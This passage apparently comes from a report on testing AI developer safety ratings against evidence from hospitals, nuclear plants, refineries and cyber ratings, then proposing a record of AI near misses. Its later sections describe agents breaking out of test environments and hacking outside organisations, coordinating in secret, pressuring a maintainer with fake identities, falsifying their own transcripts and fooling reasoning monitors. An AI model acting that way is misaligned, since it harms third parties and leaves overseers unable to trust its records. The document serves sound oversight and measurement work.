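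The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If scores and death rates both follow a bell curve, a hospital in the better half on process scores has about a 58% chance of being in the better half on survival, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The process measures also agreed only partly with one another. Hospitals that were good at giving one drug tended to be good at giving the others, with correlations of at least 0.40, but giving the drugs was less strongly correlated with giving smoking advice or treating patients quickly. Similarly, a developer that evaluates its models well may still be slow to contain an incident.

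*Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia at 3,657 hospitals. It compared hospitals at the 25th percentile of process scores with hospitals at the 75th. For heart attacks, the higher-scoring hospitals had 30-day mortality 0.6 percentage points lower and one-year mortality 1.2 points lower. The differences were at most 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia.

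Ashish Jha and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2007 study of 3,720 hospitals. *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (Lorber, 2007) summarises the study for the Commonwealth Fund, the foundation that supported it. Patients at hospitals in the top quarter of scores had 7 to 15% lower odds of death than patients at hospitals in the bottom quarter, depending on the condition.

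The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Jha's study, heart attack mortality was 10.0% in the top quarter of hospitals and 10.8% in the bottom quarter. That 0.8-point gap is only slightly larger than the 0.6 points Werner and Bradlow found, and it comes from a wider comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom quarters are nearly twice as far apart as the 25th and 75th percentiles, which Werner and Bradlow compared. The results seem to conflict mainly because "11% lower odds" sounds more impressive than "0.8 points". Anyone reading a validation study of an AI rating should ask for the absolute difference as well as the relative one.

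Small differences can matter across a country. Jha and colleagues calculated that about 2,200 fewer Americans would die each year if the bottom quarter of hospitals had the death rates of the top quarter. That number should matter to Medicare, but it is little help to a patient choosing between two hospitals. The estimate also holds only if the worst hospitals could copy whatever makes the best ones better, which may not be the treatments in the score.

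The relationship may look weak partly because death rates are noisy. *Measuring Hospital Performance* (Shih and Schoenbaum, 2007) reports that when Medicare sorted hospitals by mortality, it classed more than 98% as no different from the national rate. A hospital with few patients can have a good or bad year by chance, which process scores can't predict. The link between treatment and a hospital's underlying quality is therefore probably stronger than the 6% figure indicates, but it's hard to say by how much.

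### Marker or cause

A hospital that reliably gives aspirin may have fewer deaths because aspirin works, or because the hospital is well run in ways that nobody measured. In the second case, the aspirin score is mainly a marker of general competence.

*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) describes a way to separate a treatment's effect on mortality from the effect of other differences between hospitals. Clinical trials show how much each treatment reduces deaths, so researchers can calculate the difference in mortality that the treatment alone should produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug saves two lives for every 100 patients who take it, and that one hospital gives it to 95% of eligible patients and another to 80%. The drug should then account for a difference of 0.3 deaths per 100 eligible patients (15% of 2). If the actual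 difference is 0.9, something else must account for the other 0.6.

For most of the heart attack measures, the actual difference in one-year mortality was three times what the trials would predict, so the measured treatment accounted for roughly a third of it. The other causes could include better nursing, quicker diagnosis or, if the adjustment for illness was incomplete, healthier patients.

Whether a marker is good enough depends on who uses the score. An insurer setting premiums needs high-scoring companies to have fewer losses, but doesn't need to know why they do. A regulator who makes a practice compulsory needs the practice itself to improve outcomes. If the heart attack figures applied, raising a poor hospital's drug scores to a good hospital's level would close only about a third of the gap in deaths. An insurer that offers a discount for a practice has a similar problem, because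 companies may adopt the practice without becoming more competent in general.

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) used ambulance assignments to address the possibility that good hospitals simply attract healthier patients. Several ambulance companies often serve the same area, and which one collects a patient is close to random. Because the companies tend to favour different hospitals, similar patients from the same area end up at different hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health, much as they would in an experiment.

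Patients sent this way to hospitals with higher process scores had lower long-term mortality. Doyle and colleagues also built a combined measure from process scores, patient satisfaction, readmission rates and death rates. A two-standard-deviation improvement in this measure was associated with a 3.2-point fall in 30-day mortality and a 5.4-point fall in one-year mortality. These effects are much larger than those in the earlier studies, but the comparison is unfair because the combined measure includes the hospital's own death rates. The researchers also weighted its parts by how strongly each was related to the outcome, which probably exaggerates the effects.

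The ambulance method shows that the choice of hospital affects survival, but it can't show that the scored treatments are the reason, because patients at a hospital that reliably gives aspirin also benefit from whatever else it does well. Similar evidence about AI suppliers would support choosing one by its rating, but not a law requiring all of them to adopt the rated practices.

### Which hospital measures worked

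Some process measures predicted outcomes much better than others. Shih and Schoenbaum describe a heart failure study by Gregg Fonarow and colleagues in which no individual measure was related to deaths in hospital. Only the two measures of drug treatment were related to death or readmission within 60 to 90 days; written discharge instructions and advice on smoking were not.

In *Association of National Hospital Quality Measure adherence with long-term mortality and readmissions*, Shahian, Meyer and colleagues followed individual patients of Massachusetts General Hospital, so differences between hospitals could not affect their results. The most striking result was for heart attack patients who needed a blocked artery reopened. When the researchers included deaths in hospital, patients who waited more than 90 minutes for the procedure had about 5.5 times the risk of dying in the first 90 days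 as those treated sooner. The uncertainty range ran from 1.2 to 25 times, and the patients treated late may have been harder to treat.

The results for paperwork and advice were less clear than Fonarow's. At Massachusetts General, heart failure patients who did not get proper discharge instructions were more likely to return to hospital, and those who got no smoking advice were more likely to die, so the evidence doesn't show that only drugs and procedures matter. Measures of prompt, proven treatment still have the most convincing evidence behind them, partly because few steps separate the treatment from the result.

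Heart attack patients who received between 50 and 99% of the recommended care survived about as well as those who received all of it, while those who received less than 50% did worse. If the same pattern holds for AI safety practices, a rating may be more useful for identifying weak developers than for ranking strong ones.

A badly worded measure can even reward poor care. *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* examines eight measures, one of which gives credit when certain lung cancer patients do not have surgery as their first treatment. The measure was meant to encourage giving drugs or radiation first, but it also gave credit for patients who had no treatment at all (16.4% of eligible patients). Patients whose care complied with the measure had markedly worse survival. An AI rating could have the same flaw if it gave credit for "no unsafe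 release" to a company that found nothing unsafe because it ran no tests.

For six of the other seven cancer measures, patients whose care met the standard lived longer, but the measures did not consistently separate good hospitals from poor ones. A practice can help individual patients and still be a poor basis for ranking hospitals, for example because most hospitals already follow it.

Process scores also tend to become less useful for comparing organizations as everyone improves. Doyle and colleagues followed a fixed set of 13 measures at about 3,000 hospitals. The average score rose from 73.2 out of 100 in 2005 to 97.8 in 2015, and the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.4. Patients probably benefited, but an insurer comparing hospitals would have learned less from the scores each year. Similarly, having a published safety policy already does little to distinguish one frontier AI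 developer from another.

### Accreditation

A hospital accreditor inspects the whole organisation and passes or fails it, much as an AI auditor might. To receive Medicare payments, a US hospital has to pay a private accreditor or accept an inspection by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used records of 4.2 million admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection.

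| Outcome | Accredited | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, but their figures make this less certain. The gap of 0.4 points in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. This missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that they had set because they were making four main comparisons, though the small fall in medical readmissions met it. The gap in deaths is also not much smaller than the one Werner and Bradlow found for heart attack scores.

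The study compares two kinds of inspection, so it does not show whether inspection is better than none. State-inspected hospitals were also smaller, more often rural and less likely to have an intensive care unit than the others, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for these differences.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that accreditation can't improve every aspect of quality, so researchers should test it against the outcomes it is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, but an insurer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, including harm the inspection was never meant to prevent. An AI rater could avoid this dispute by naming, before anyone collects the data, the outcomes a rating should predict.

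The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which has over 80% of the market, and those accredited by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares the Joint Commission with one rival on 24 outcomes. Only heart failure mortality differed significantly (P = 0.0167). With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

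Results from other countries are mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of published research, counts 15 studies in which accreditation was associated with better clinical outcomes and 5 in which it was not. This count weights small and large studies equally, and researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant overall improvement after accreditation and a possible rise in hospital deaths, which the researchers could not explain. They considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, and those patients are severely ill anyway.

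*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower in inspection weeks (uncertainty range 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the difference was 0.38 points.

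Hospitals can't choose the week of an unannounced inspection, so the drop in deaths during inspections is fairly good evidence that staff behaviour under observation saved lives. The improvement disappeared afterwards. The researchers found no change in infections or the other safety measures they examined, so nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. An AI auditor on site may likewise see a company at its best. Logs the company created in ordinary weeks, before it knew about the audit, would give a better idea of normal practice.

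### Nuclear power

Serious accidents at nuclear plants are extremely rare, so researchers there have to use smaller events, as AI raters will. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether staff opinions predict such events. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed randomly chosen workers and got 2,876 usable replies from 63 sites, 97% of the nuclear sites operating in the United States. The final questionnaire asked workers how far they agreed with 60 statements about safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that affect how safely people work. One statement was about whether they could report their own mistakes without fear.

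The researchers then correlated each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
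| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that concern the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
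| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six measures were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three were significant in both years. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 tests, so it almost certainly doesn't explain all 13. The significant correlations each account for 7 to 20% of the variation between sites. The low end is about the same as the 6% for heart attack care, although Morrow and colleagues call their effects medium-sized and Bradley and colleagues call theirs small.

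Among the 11 measures, inspection findings and levels of oversight are the regulator's judgments rather than outcomes in the usual sense, and an inspector may notice the same low morale that staff report in a survey. Shutdowns, impurities and lost output depend less on anyone's opinion, so their correlations with the survey in 2011 (−0.27, −0.45 and −0.31) are better evidence that the survey measured something about how the plant was run.

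The survey may also have reflected problems that staff already knew about. Workers at a plant that had just had two emergency shutdowns might well rate its safety culture lower. If the plant had more shutdowns the next year, the survey would seem to predict them even if it added no information to the plant's record. A rating is worth producing only if it forecasts better than a count of the previous year's events, and the 2011 correlations don't show whether the survey does, because they don't control for the 2010 record.

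Morrow and colleagues also used the nine parts of the survey together to explain each measure. For nine of the 11 measures in 2010, they explained 23 to 52% of the variation. These figures are inflated, because with nine predictors and 63 sites, random numbers would explain about 15% on average (9 divided by 62). After the usual correction, the parts of the survey explained 12% of the variation in shutdowns in 2010 and 6% in 2011, compared with 43% and 39% of the variation in safety concerns reported to the regulator.

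The best single predictor in the survey was "questioning attitude", which covers whether people promptly identify and report problems. Sites with low scores on it had more staff taking concerns to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Personal responsibility for safety was among the worst predictors. Nearly everyone strongly agreed that raising concerns was their own responsibility, with an average score of 6.54 out of 7, so the answers couldn't distinguish one site from another. People also tend to judge themselves more kindly than they judge their employer.

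The link between safety culture and worker injuries is better described as inconsistent than absent, although injuries are often cited as the one measure that safety culture failed to predict. The correlation was almost zero in 2010. In 2011 it was −0.25, which only just missed significance and was practically the same as the −0.26 for recurring weaknesses, which was significant. Two parts of the survey, decision-making and questioning attitude, were significantly related to injuries in 2011.

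Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish that safety culture causes good performance. A well-funded plant may have both newer equipment and happier staff, and the equipment might be preventing the shutdowns. Earlier research they review suggests that behaviour predicts safety outcomes better than attitudes do. In one five-year study, safe behaviour predicted accident rates in the following year, while staff opinions about safety did not predict them directly.

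### Refineries and chemical plants

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. The Baker Panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, independently reviewed BP's US refineries. It reported in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its control of fires, explosions and toxic releases was acceptable.

AI raters could make the same mistake with events that are easy to count, such as offensive replies from a chatbot. A company could nearly eliminate those while its defences against model theft stayed the same.

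The American Petroleum Institute later published a standard, RP 754, that sorts measures of process safety into four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** releases of dangerous material with the more serious consequences.
- **Tier 2:** smaller releases.
- **Tier 3:** challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief valve that has to open.
- **Tier 4:** the performance of the management system, such as whether staff complete inspections on time.

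The tiers form a pyramid, with few events at the top and many at the bottom. This shape doesn't prove that a site with fewer events at the bottom will also have fewer at the top. Small leaks from worn seals may have little in common with the failures that destroy a refinery. To test for a link, researchers would have to compare each site's Tier 3 and Tier 4 results with its Tier 1 events in later years, adjusting for the site's size and hours of operation.

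Such a test is hard because companies choose their own measures for the lower two tiers. One site may count every alarm, while another counts only those that shut down equipment. An AI rater comparing near misses across companies would therefore need common definitions from the start, particularly for minor events.

### Cybersecurity ratings

Security ratings are probably the closest existing product to a rating of AI developers. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan an organisation's systems from the internet for signs such as outdated software, then sell the score to insurers and customers. Insurers also send applicants questionnaires about their defences and can later compare the answers with claims.

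Both companies have publicised analyses, done with the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, that link poor scores to more security incidents or claims. These analyses are relevant because they use real losses, but the rating companies profit from a favourable answer, and a broker has an interest in showing that cyber risk is measurable. An independent test would fix the scores in advance, include every company in the sample and publish the results whether or not they were favourable.

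Even an honest analysis can mislead if it ignores company size. A large company has more computers for the scanner to fault and for criminals to attack, so it could have both a lower score and more breaches without being more careless than a small one. Differences in detection can have the opposite effect and hide a real link between scores and breaches, because a company with good monitoring will discover and report breaches that a careless company never notices. Insurance claims data avoid some of this problem because policyholders have a financial reason to report losses, but the data leave out uninsured companies and losses too small to claim.

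The marker problem is especially clear with outside scans. An outdated web server may let an attacker in, but it may also suggest that the company neglects systems the scanner can't see. If so, replacing that one server would raise the score far more than it would improve security.

A rating that predicts claims fairly weakly can still be useful to a cyber insurer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of low-rated companies and 1% of high-rated ones make a claim each year. With 1,000 policyholders in each group, the insurer can expect about 40 claims from the low-rated group and 10 from the high-rated group, so it has good reason to charge them different premiums. But 96% of the low-rated companies would make no claim, so an insurer that took a low rating as a forecast of a breach would be wrong about most of them. An insurer of frontier AI developers would have perhaps nine customers,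 so its errors would not average out in the same way.

### Using these results for AI

The hospital and nuclear results give some guidance on which AI indicators deserve more weight. Measures of whether an organisation did something promptly, such as reopening an artery within 90 minutes, have better support than measures of whether it holds a certificate. For a developer, the nearest equivalents are the time it takes to contain an incident and the share of serious security findings it has fixed. But these are only analogies. Doctors had clinical trials of rapid treatment before anyone scored hospitals on it, and AI safety has little comparable evidence.

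The nuclear survey also suggests an indicator that existing AI ratings lack. A rater could ask a random sample of a developer's staff, in confidence, whether people report problems and whether managers act on them. About 46 replies per nuclear site were enough for a reasonably stable overall average, though not for all nine parts of the survey. AI staff who own shares in their employer may give flattering answers, so the rater should compare the results with other evidence.

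AI raters will find it hard to repeat most of these studies because there are so few frontier developers. Medicare researchers had thousands of hospitals, and even the nuclear study had 63 sites. Morrow and colleagues mention research on 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which is still more than the number of frontier developers. The correlations between safety attitudes and accidents went in the expected direction, but the sample was too small for any of them to be significant.

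The hospitals and nuclear plants also changed slowly. Aspirin works much the same way from year to year, and most reactors running in 2011 had also run in 2010. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times over the period a validation study must cover, so a practice that prevented incidents at the start may prevent far fewer by the end.

Finally, in these industries, someone other than the scored organisation could check the outcomes. Medicare has records of patient deaths, and a nuclear operator can hardly conceal an emergency shutdown from its regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also estimates how close individual events came to damaging a reactor. AI developers mostly decide what counts as an incident and whether to tell anyone. Until there is a common record of incidents, a study of AI ratings could easily make the most open companies look the least safe,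 because they report more of their incidents.

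## Building a record of near misses

A rater can't simply count incident reports, because the most open developers tend to report the most incidents. The rater has to define which events qualify, grade how serious they were, measure how much activity produced them and estimate how many went unnoticed. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed enough incidents in 2026 to show how each step would work.

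### What counts as an event

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine industries. It distinguishes between hazards (flaws in a system), near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), and harm events (events that did cause harm). For example, an internet connection left open in a test environment is a hazard. If a model goes online through it, that is a near miss, and if the model then deletes a real company's data, that is a harm event.

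By those definitions, the worst incidents of 2026 were harm events. They are still near misses for a rating concerned with catastrophes, because controls failed but the far more serious harm those controls guard against did not occur. A rater should collect harm events as well as near misses, since excluding every event that did some damage would remove the most informative cases.

Definitions based on how an event happened can exclude important cases. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running AI systems. A definition that required such an escape would exclude Anthropic's models, which went online through a connection left open by mistake, and the agents AISI tested, which had been given internet access on purpose.

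Definitions based on the model's motives are no better, because the explanation for an incident may change. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want). After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

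It seems better to ask whether the AI system did something outside its authorised task. A developer would report any case where a system got past a control and acted on a computer, account or person outside that task, whether or not harm followed. The operator has to write down the task's limits beforehand, because otherwise the operator could decide afterwards that almost anything was allowed. In Anthropic's incidents, none of the instructions to the models specified which systems the models could attack.

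The definition of a near miss should also cover unauthorized access to a restricted model. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating.

For blocked attempts, developers probably need to report only totals. On 8 May, for example, an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet during training and failed. If developers filed a full report on every such attempt, the control failures would be hard to find among them.

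### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

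Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's first relevant alert came on 19 July and concerned different activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server for software packages. They took the server offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next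 day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A record linking the events of May, June and July might have made the pattern easier to see. This judgement is partly hindsight, because OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts led to no incident.

The OpenAI announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. One model gained access to a company's database. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The third broke into a company's web application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations,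 and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case that began on 25 July, three days before AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. An agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* notes that a private security tester reported similar behaviour at about the same time.

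The table counts days from the start of each event, with a range where only the month is public.

| Start | Developer | Controls that failed | Who detected it | Days to detection | Days to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Network isolation, live monitoring | Anthropic, after a first search had missed it | 182–242 | More than 210 |
| April (earliest of three incidents) | Anthropic | Network isolation, live monitoring | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | 85–114 | 91–120 |
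| 26 May | OpenAI | Block on internet access | An internal OpenAI team | About 0 | At most 92 |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Access limits on an internal server, response to an alert | OpenAI's monitoring | 1 for the first alert, 9 for the full compromise | At most 61 |
| 11 July | OpenAI | Network isolation, separation between agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI to make the connection | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
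| 25 July | Anthropic and OpenAI models, tested by AISI | Limits on the task, live monitoring | AISI's general security monitoring | 3 | 10 |

These times depend on which event the rater counts from. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 8 days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, 11 days after the agents got online that month and 54 days after agents had first done so in May. A rater that lists the May, June and July events separately, and notes that they are related, doesn't have to choose one start date.

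A full record should have a separate column for the date the victim found out. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents. In a case involving Australia's Medicare portal, the access took place on 18 June, but the government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later.

It is also unclear whose record the AISI case belongs on. Anthropic trained the model behind most of the actions, but AISI ran the test, chose to allow internet access and, in some runs, misconfigured the task. Anthropic's own incidents happened in environments that an outside partner had built. The record should name the model's developer, the operator and the builder of the environment, so a rater can decide how much responsibility each bears.

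Few cases come from developers with low ratings, but this is weak evidence about how safe they are. One such case involves ROME, an agent that a team linked to Alibaba was training. The team reported that ROME had used their processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside server, and that a cloud firewall had alerted them. They described this in a technical paper about building the model, so someone looking only for incident reports would probably have missed it.

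### Grading severity

Experts often disagree about how serious an AI incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and rated each one for ten types of harm. Their agreement was only "fair" on the usual scale, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a three-point gap between ratings counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

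Reviewers might agree more often if the grades were based on observable facts instead of an overall impression. The following scale is an untested example.

| Grade | What the AI system did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Got past a control but reached only its operator's own systems | OpenAI's package server in June |
| 2 | Reached an outside system or person without permission, but took and damaged nothing | The main events in the AISI case |
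| 3 | Took, changed or deleted outside data, or gained control of outside systems | Hugging Face |
| 4 | Injured someone or seriously disrupted an essential service | None in the table of incidents |
| 5 | Caused many deaths or damage on a similar scale | None |

This scale rates events by what happened, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. The AISI case gets only a 2 because a person refused the malicious code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The record should therefore include a separate entry for what stopped each event. Judging how likely the event was to end in catastrophe is a further, separate step.

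Grades also need revising as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic reported that in its most serious incident, a model had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic's later assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A rater should keep both versions with their dates, because it is useful to know whether a developer's first reports tend to understate the damage.

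### Measuring exposure

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them led to break-ins, or about 4 per 100,000. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8%, which is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate.

The two rates measure different things. AISI had given its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have obtained it. AISI also included failed attempts to cause harm, whereas Anthropic reported only break-ins. Some of AISI's tasks were misconfigured so that they wrongly appeared unsolvable within the intended limits, which probably made the agent more likely to look for solutions outside them.

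Runs also differ in length. Those in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gives a model far more opportunity to cause trouble than a ten-minute test. The agent-hour, one AI agent working for one hour, is therefore a better unit than the run. Developers should report agent-hours separately for agents with and without internet access, and with and without their usual safety filters, because a single total would hide most of the differences in risk.

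A comparison within AISI's test avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely about 2% of the time. But one agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so some of the nine runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one had.

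Links like these also make it hard to say how many events occurred. The AISI case could count as one incident, as 10 (one per run) or as 19 (one per action), and the attack on Hugging Face could count as one or as 700 (one per agent). Anthropic's four incidents all involved the same testing partner and an internet connection that should have been closed. It seems best to count each connected chain of actions as one incident and to list the number of runs and agents, and any shared cause, beside it. Otherwise a developer that runs many copies of an agent would seem to have hundreds of failures.

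### Estimating what nobody found

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. If it had checked a hypothetical 5% of them at random, the chance of including at least one of the six runs that led to break-ins would have been 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

A small developer could easily find no break-ins even if it reviewed every run. If it had the same rate of break-ins as Anthropic and 1,000 runs to review, it would have a 96% chance of finding none.

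Repeating a search gives some idea of what the first one missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. A rater can estimate the total number of incidents in a similar way, by multiplying the numbers found in two searches and dividing by the number found in both. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and a much wider one found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that few incidents remain undiscovered.

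That estimate assumes the two searches were independent, and they probably weren't. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider search. It also used AI to review transcripts both times, so both searches could have missed the same kinds of event. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, but only the 9.2 million with signs of internet access got a closer review. With so few incidents, finding one more would also change the estimate considerably.

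A rater can measure detection more directly by planting faults, such as a harmless staged violation, without warning the staff who are supposed to notice them. The rater can then estimate the true number of events by dividing the number reported by the share of planted faults that staff detected.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Events reported | 12 | 5 |
| Planted faults detected | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
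| Implied number of events | 12 / 0.6 = 20 | 5 / 0.2 = 25 |
| Agent-hours | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Implied events per 100,000 agent-hours | 5 | 2.5 |

Developer A has more reported events than developer B. Correcting for detection makes B look worse, but A has the higher rate once exposure is also included. A rater who published only the number of reports would have ranked the two developers correctly, but only by luck.

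Ten planted faults are too few for a reliable correction. A developer that catches 6 of 10 could have a true detection rate from 26% to 88% (the 95% confidence interval), which implies between 14 and 46 events for A. The range for B is 9 to 198. With 100 planted faults and the same detection rates, the ranges would still overlap, at about 17 to 24 for A and 17 to 39 for B. The correction is more useful for showing that a low count is weak evidence of few events than for ranking two developers.

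The calculation also assumes that real events are as easy to detect as planted ones. This is often doubtful, because people who plant faults tend to choose kinds of failure that are already known. If real events are harder to detect, the true number of events is higher than the estimate.

Anthropic tested new monitors on its known incidents. Those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

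Raters can reduce the problem by planting several kinds of fault and correcting the event count for each kind separately. Suppose a developer detects 9 of 10 planted obvious faults and 1 of 10 planted subtle ones, and reports nine obvious events and two subtle ones. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives an estimate of 10 obvious events and 20 subtle ones, or 30 in total. Using the combined detection rate of 50% would give an estimate of only 22.

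Finally, a company may detect an event and leave it out of its report. If developer A reports only half of what it detects, its 12 reports imply 40 events. The rater can test for this by checking whether the planted faults appear in the company's submitted incident log, provided the people who compile the log don't know which events are staged.

### Checking a company's account

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies involved. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable.

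OpenAI also decided what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it officially began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The May events and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope, so the review could not establish whether the company should have acted sooner, which is the main question for a rating of incident response.

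Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access, including transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews in which staff may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation also requires running the models involved and searching their training data for similar behaviour. It suggests that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts more quickly.

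Voluntary disclosure can leave even members of Congress without answers. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, a group of members complained that Anthropic had refused to provide information they requested. They also objected that the company's earliest known incident, then thought to be the one from April, had gone undetected for about three months.

The transcripts may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained small but successful falsifications. A rater should therefore compare transcripts with logs that the agents can't change, such as records of network traffic, since unusual traffic is what alerted AISI.

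### What developers must report by law

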